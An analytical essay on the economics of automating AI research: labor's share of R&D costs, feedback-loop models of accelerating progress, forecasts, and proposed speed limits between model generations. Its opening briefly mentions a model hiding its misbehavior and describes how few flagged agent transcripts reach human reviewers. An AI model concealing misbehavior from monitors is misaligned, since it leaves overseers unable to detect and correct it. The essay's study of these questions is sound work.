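Safety research could fall behind because AI does best where success is easy to measure, and safety is hard to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehavior. The agents that closed 97% of the gap had a score to optimize, and even then their method didn't transfer well to large models. A company that automates whatever it can measure will tend to automate capability research first.

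Companies also decide how much AI labor each kind of research gets. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute during the week in July that the company measured. The company says this understates its effort, because safety research needs less compute than training frontier models. But if a lead of a few months is worth billions of dollars, managers will be tempted to put additional AI researchers on capabilities.

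High pay makes human oversight expensive. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for closer inspection, and that about 50 of them reach a person. If people spent an hour on each flagged transcript, Anthropic would need 2,500 full-time reviewers, almost half its present workforce. This is the clearest case of expensive labor encouraging automation in a way that matters for safety, although no company could review that much work by hand even at ordinary wages.

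Automation would probably help some types of safety research more than others. Research with a clear measure of success, such as finding known kinds of flaws, should speed up along with capability research, but judging whether a new model's good behavior is genuine may not.

### Proposals to slow research automation

Making AI labor more expensive would do little to reduce companies' motive to automate. At $22 an hour, the agents in Anthropic's experiment would have cost less than the average employee even after a 1,000% tax, and a company racing its rivals might pay more for AI than for people. Rules that restrain all competitors equally would address the motive better, because no company could get ahead by ignoring the danger.

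Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress in September 2026 and outlined legislation in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and controls on the overall pace of progress. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), he suggests a speed limit under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

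How much a wait slows research depends on how much better the new model is. If it would make research g times as fast, a wait of W days delays the next model by

W × (1 − 1/g) days

because the company keeps working at the old speed in the meantime.

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 13 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 38 days |
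| 10 times | 13 days | 68 days |

A wait therefore slows research only a little while AI assistance is modest, and more as progress speeds up, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it. It also gives safety researchers a head start, because Anthropic's version bars using the new model only for research that improves capabilities. But the two kinds of research aren't always easy to tell apart, and a company could avoid a wait by releasing a series of slightly better models, none of which counts as much stronger.

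A company that waits alone gives up part of its lead. If a three-month lead is worth $3 billion, as in the example above, the 38-day delay in the table would cost about $1.2 billion. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mostly change who is in front. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the smaller steps. Investors may have expected rules that would bind competitors too, or thought the delay was too short to matter.

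Critics who fear a loss of control think the waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

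Even that would not satisfy Lifland (2026), who thinks in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China isn't that long, so he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

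David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Making every company wait equally long does tend to preserve their current ranking, and Anthropic is near the top. But it would also stop the leading company from using its best model to pull further ahead.

Any such rule requires someone to determine how much AI is speeding up research, and companies may not describe this neutrally. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document gave a figure just below 2 and described a higher one as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the company's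 early warning threshold by then.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies confidentially report several measures to governments, including how they divide their compute and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labor. The capital share would be easy to collect, but it also rises when a company buys more chips for its human researchers. Regulators could combine it with headcount and records of how staff spend their time to help tell whether AI is replacing researchers or making them more productive.

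## How does the labor share change forecasts of AI-driven research?

The labor share strongly affects how much a company gains when AI multiplies its research labor but its chips stay the same. It has less effect on whether progress then keeps speeding up, which depends mostly on whether better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. Anthropic's models already improve about twice as fast as they used to, but the measurements are too uncertain to show how much weight forecasts should give to labor.

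### One jump in research labor

Suppose AI gives Larkfield ten times as much research labor while its R&D compute stays the same. With a Cobb–Douglas function, research output rises by a factor of 10^a, where a is labor's share of research costs. Output is 1.4 times its old level at the 15% share from Anthropic's third-quarter accounts, and 2.8 times at 45%, the upper limit for OpenAI's research staff.

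If labor and compute are complements, output has a ceiling, because a company with unlimited researchers can still run only so many experiments. For an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, the most the company can produce is its old output times

(1−a)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor share | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 1.16 times | 1.17 times | 1.18 times |
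| 0.5 | 45% | 1.68 times | 1.80 times | 1.82 times |
| 0.8 | 15% | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2.4 times | 4.4 times | 10.9 times |
| 1 | 15% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | No ceiling |
| 1 | 45% | 2.8 times | 7.9 times | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as much labor brings most of the possible gain. The ceilings at this elasticity are lower than the 1.4 and 3.3 given earlier for free AI labor, because here Larkfield has no chips to move from running AI researchers to running experiments. At 0.8, tripling the labor share raises the ceiling almost sixfold. Both elasticities are plausible, so a forecaster who is unsure of the elasticity and the labor share can defend almost any ceiling between 1.2 and 11.

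### How progress can feed on itself

A jump in labor speeds up research once. The speedup can continue if research produces better software, which then does more research on the same chips. A formula for this loop, based on a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, is

growth rate of A = c × (L^a × K^(1−a))^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles when the same result takes half the compute. By one simple measure, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. L is research labor and K is compute for experiments. Their weights, a and 1−a, equal their cost shares if companies buy the cheapest mix of the two. The constant c only sets the units.

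The exponent λ describes how much faster software improves when a company increases both labor and compute. If λ is 0.6, doubling both makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of the extra work overlaps. The exponent β describes how much harder progress gets as the easy improvements run out. If β is 0.6, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about a third unless the company increases its effort.

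While people do the research, L grows only when the company hires. Once AI does all of it, L also depends on A. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research labor, L rises in proportion to A. With a fixed number of chips, the growth rate is then proportional to A^(aλ−β), so growth accelerates only if aλ is greater than β. A small labor share makes this unlikely, because extra AI researchers add little when experiments are the larger input.

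The result changes if better software also proportionally reduces the compute each experiment needs. The same chips can then run more experiments, so K also rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. The labor share no longer affects the result because labor and experiments now grow at the same rate.

The strength of the loop is aλ/β in one case and λ/β in the other. Growth accelerates when the strength is above 1, and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last when it is below 1.

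Nobody observes λ and β directly, but Cunningham and colleagues show that when progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They use threefold yearly growth for both, which makes λ/β equal to 1. They also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold yearly efficiency gains for the whole training process, including the stages after the main run. The table gives the strength of the loop for each efficiency figure, with effort still growing threefold a year.

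| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fixed experiment costs, labor share 15% | Fixed experiment costs, labor share 45% | Experiments get cheaper, any labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.17 | 0.51 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 0.31 | 0.94 | 2.1 |

Every combination in the table is at or above 1 if experiments get cheaper, but none reaches 1 if they cost as much as before.

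The labor share still affects the speed of progress even where the condition doesn't depend on it. The next table shows how much Larkfield's software efficiency would improve in the first year if automation suddenly gave it 100 times as much research labor, its chips stayed fixed and λ were 0.6.

| Yearly gain before automation | Cost of an experiment | Labor share 15% | Labor share 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
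| 3-fold | Unchanged | 3.3-fold | 12-fold |
| 3-fold | Falls as software improves | 5.3-fold | 45-fold |
| 10-fold | Unchanged | 14-fold | 1,800-fold |
| 10-fold | Falls as software improves | No limit after 11 months | No limit after 5 months |

In the last row, the formula goes to infinity. No real process does that, so something outside the formula would have to stop the acceleration. In the first row, by contrast, the labor share is 15%, and a hundred times the labor adds fairly little to the 2.3-fold efficiency improvement that Larkfield would have had without automation and with no growth in staff or chips.

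### Do experiments get cheaper?

They do if researchers can test ideas at a fixed level of capability, but not if the tests have to keep up with the company's largest model.

Real research probably falls somewhere between these cases. Suppose that when software becomes four times as efficient, experiments become only half as expensive. If efficiency used to triple each year, the strength of the loop would be 0.58 at a labor share of 15% and 0.73 at 45%. If it used to grow tenfold each year, the strength would be 1.2 at 15% and 1.5 at 45%. So under the tenfold estimate, growth would accelerate at either labor share with only a partial fall in the cost of experiments. Under the threefold estimate, growth would only hold steady even if that cost fell in full proportion to efficiency gains.

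Efficiency gains may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues use figures from Gundlach and colleagues' work, in which efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements pay off only in ever larger models, a company with a fixed number of chips would run out of improvements that work at its scale. With efficiency improving 1.5-fold a year, the loop's strength would be below 0.4 even if experiments needed less compute.

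AI may also run out of improvements that it can find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. A company would make a burst of progress, then return to the pace at which people can find the remaining improvements.

Such a burst can also end because AI improves only part of the process. If half the compute in a training run goes to a step that AI can optimize, cutting that step's compute to zero would only double efficiency. Code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Progress on these parts could meet the condition for acceleration for a while and then stall, whatever the labor share.

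### What the forecasting models assume

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was one of the earliest formal models of this process. Davidson started from the training compute that AI would need to do all cognitive work, and assumed that AI would gradually take over research as models approached that level. His central estimate was about three years between AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. In the model, chips also improve during those years, so the conditions for a fixed number of chips describe only part of it.

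In 2025 the research group Forethought asked whether software could take off without more chips. With the 50% labor weight in its essay on compute bottlenecks, this would still require λ/β to exceed 2 if experiments did not come to need less compute. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

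Much of the evidence on λ/β comes from Epoch AI's work on how quickly software improves and how quickly research inputs grow. The labor share affects estimates of λ/β too, because growth in research effort is an average of growth in labor and compute, weighted by their costs. Suppose a company doubles its staff, quadruples its compute and triples its software efficiency every year. With a labor share of 15%, its research effort grows 3.6-fold and λ/β is 0.86. With a share of 45%, effort grows 2.9-fold and λ/β is 1.02. A higher labor share makes past research look more productive, because the company made the same progress with less growth in effort.

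Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research effort increases when AI gets more capable, rather than assuming that efficiency and AI labor rise together. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. In their calibration, acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

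They compare this with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March 2026. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when its benefit to engineers was roughly zero, so a fourfold gain is 9% per point. They treat 9% as too high, partly because labor is only one part of research. Counting only the effect on labor gives 1.3% per point at a labor share of 15% and 4% at 45%, both far below the threshold. But these are averages over more than a year, and the latest points may well have added more than the early ones.

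Their paper also calculates the loop's strength from spending. It multiplies AI labor's share of research costs by an estimate of how well a more capable model replaces a larger number of AI workers. Their figures imply that the loop's strength is one to two times AI labor's cost share. With research fully automated and experiments no cheaper, that gives 0.15 to 0.3 at a share of 15%, and 0.44 to 0.88 at 45%. The strength would reach 1 only if AI labor made up at least half of research spending.

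So far, AI-driven research seems to use a much smaller share of compute. In one July week, for example, it used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute. But the share can change quickly. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1%.

Even so, two of the paper's coauthors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call the calibration very loose and don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming.

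The forecasts with the most precise dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A significant reason was that the group now expected smaller speedups from AI that has automated only part of the research. A low labor share is also a reason to expect smaller speedups from partial automation.

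In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), automating a fraction f of the work multiplies effective research labor by 1/(1−f). Automating half of the work therefore doubles effective labor, which raises research output by 11% if the labor share is 15% and by 37% if it is 45%. At 90% automation, output is 1.4 times its original level with the lower share and 2.8 times with the higher one. At 99%, it is 2 times and 7.9 times. The labor share therefore makes only a modest difference for most of the path to full automation.

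This may be one reason the predicted date isn't very sensitive to the labor share. METR found that two assumptions move the date most: how quickly software gets harder to improve, and how gradually automation spreads. The other parameters, including the exponents on labor and compute, have modest effects. Most of the sample runs reach 99% automation by the early to middle 2030s. In those runs, software grows very quickly but more slowly than an exponential, so automation can bring fast progress even though the loop doesn't sustain its own acceleration.

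Forecasts that rely on judgment instead of a model vary just as widely. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the combined growth rate of training compute and software efficiency would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Clark's forecast concerns a different event from METR's, and his company is trying to make that event happen.

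### When progress pays for more chips

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed number of chips, which isolates the effect of software but doesn't match the companies' plans. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extend this feedback loop to the whole economy, where abundant AI labor could also speed up other technologies and the production of goods.

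A small labor share strengthens this financial loop. If Larkfield doubles its research compute, output rises 80% at a labor share of 15% but only 46% at a share of 45%. A low share is therefore a reason to doubt that software alone will take off and to expect rapid progress from a company that can keep buying chips.

The financial loop is slower because factories and data centers take years to build, and governments can interrupt it more easily. A limit on chips would remove most of the growth in research at a company with a low labor share, but a company whose research depends mainly on labor could keep accelerating its research with the chips it already has.

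### How fast is progress now?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically faster progress. In its stock-market filing of November 2, 2026, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic amended the filing eight days later to say that it had met the threshold. The company based this on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

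A company can meet the threshold with one model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic doesn't think it is close to having such a model. A company can also meet the threshold by making as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. Under its policy, Anthropic compares the new pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

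The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of research from doubling researchers' productivity, and the labor share explains why they differ so much. If every researcher at Larkfield produced twice as much, research would speed up by only 11% at a labor share of 15% and 37% at 45%. To double the pace through labor alone, Larkfield would need about 100 times as much labor at a 15% share and 4.7 times as much at 45%. Cotra's estimate that each researcher would have to be four to nine times as fast corresponds to a labor weight of 32% to 50%.

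METR's assessment is the best outside evidence on the pace of progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR analyzed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says METR's central estimate is that recent progress has been twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. Public results also suggest a speedup. Anthropic says the length of tasks AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, which is 1.75 times as fast.

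We can use METR's estimate to work out how much weight labor would need to account for AI's part of the speedup. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, measured in logarithms, it made progress 1.74 times as fast. If AI also quadrupled researchers' output, as staff reported, labor's weight would have to be about 40%. The weight would be at most 25% if AI caused less than half of the doubling, as Tadepalli's calculation suggests once the added compute is counted. If the true speedup was only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's confidence interval, the weight would be at most 19%, even if AI caused all of the speedup.

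These weights cover nearly the whole range of recorded labor shares, so we can't use the measured acceleration to determine which share is right. The fourfold gain is also weakly supported. In a review from May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Labor's weight would have to be larger if the true gain was less than fourfold or if λ is below 1.

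Accounts differ on when Anthropic crossed its threshold. METR thinks the models of mid-July may already have met it, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking they had not. Cotra concludes from the later assessment that Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic's November decision is harder to check because it depends on forecasts, and the filing doesn't identify the future models, the expected acceleration or the dates.

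Anthropic's plans for this stage focus on oversight. Zinner describes a plan to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for dangerous behavior by people and AI systems. In its policy, the company separates such plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't commit to following alone.

A doubled pace doesn't show that progress has started to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a measure similar to the loop's strength, which compares how much each improvement helps the next against how quickly research gets harder. Progress can be rapid while this measure is below 1 if research is very productive, and the measure can rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. Larkfield's 12-fold year in the earlier table, for example, had a loop strength of only 0.45.

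Cotra points out that if Anthropic's acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz makes a similar extrapolation and reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. On a fixed number of chips, progress would compound only if the feedback loop had a strength above 1. Anthropic is adding chips quickly, so its progress could keep accelerating even with a weaker loop, but only while it keeps adding them.

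### Do today's shares apply to such large changes?

Labor's share of costs describes how much 1% more labor would add, but these forecasts concern ten or a hundred times as much labor. A critic could reasonably say that this year's payroll is the wrong basis for them.

The labor share alone isn't enough to forecast the effect of a single large jump in research labor. Suppose labor's share starts at 15% and research labor then grows 100-fold. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, labor's weight falls to 5%, because experiments have become the scarce input. At an elasticity of 1.2, it rises to 28%. Starting from 45%, it would fall to 21% or rise to 64%. A forecaster who keeps the weight constant will predict too much progress if the elasticity is 0.8 and too little if it is 1.2.

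The feedback condition, by contrast, concerns small changes. Whether growth is accelerating at a given moment depends on how much a slightly better model speeds up research then. The current labor weight is therefore the right one, but analysts have to update it as automation spreads. Cunningham and colleagues note that a loop that sustains itself today may not do so later. They add that even if companies misjudge the best mix of inputs, cost shares still show what the companies believe more labor or compute is worth.

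A more serious problem is that AI may do more than add labor. The labor share reflects the value of adding researchers like the current ones, but a system with better judgment could also get more out of each chip by choosing more useful experiments. Anthropic tested models' judgment on 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview's suggested next step was better than the human's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. The test favors the model because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice could have been better.

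If better judgment made every chip-hour 20% more useful, research output would rise by 17% at a labor share of 15% and by 11% at a labor share of 45%. A company that spends nearly everything on compute has the most to gain from using that compute well, so a forecast that treats AI only as extra staff will underestimate how much AI can add to such a company's research.
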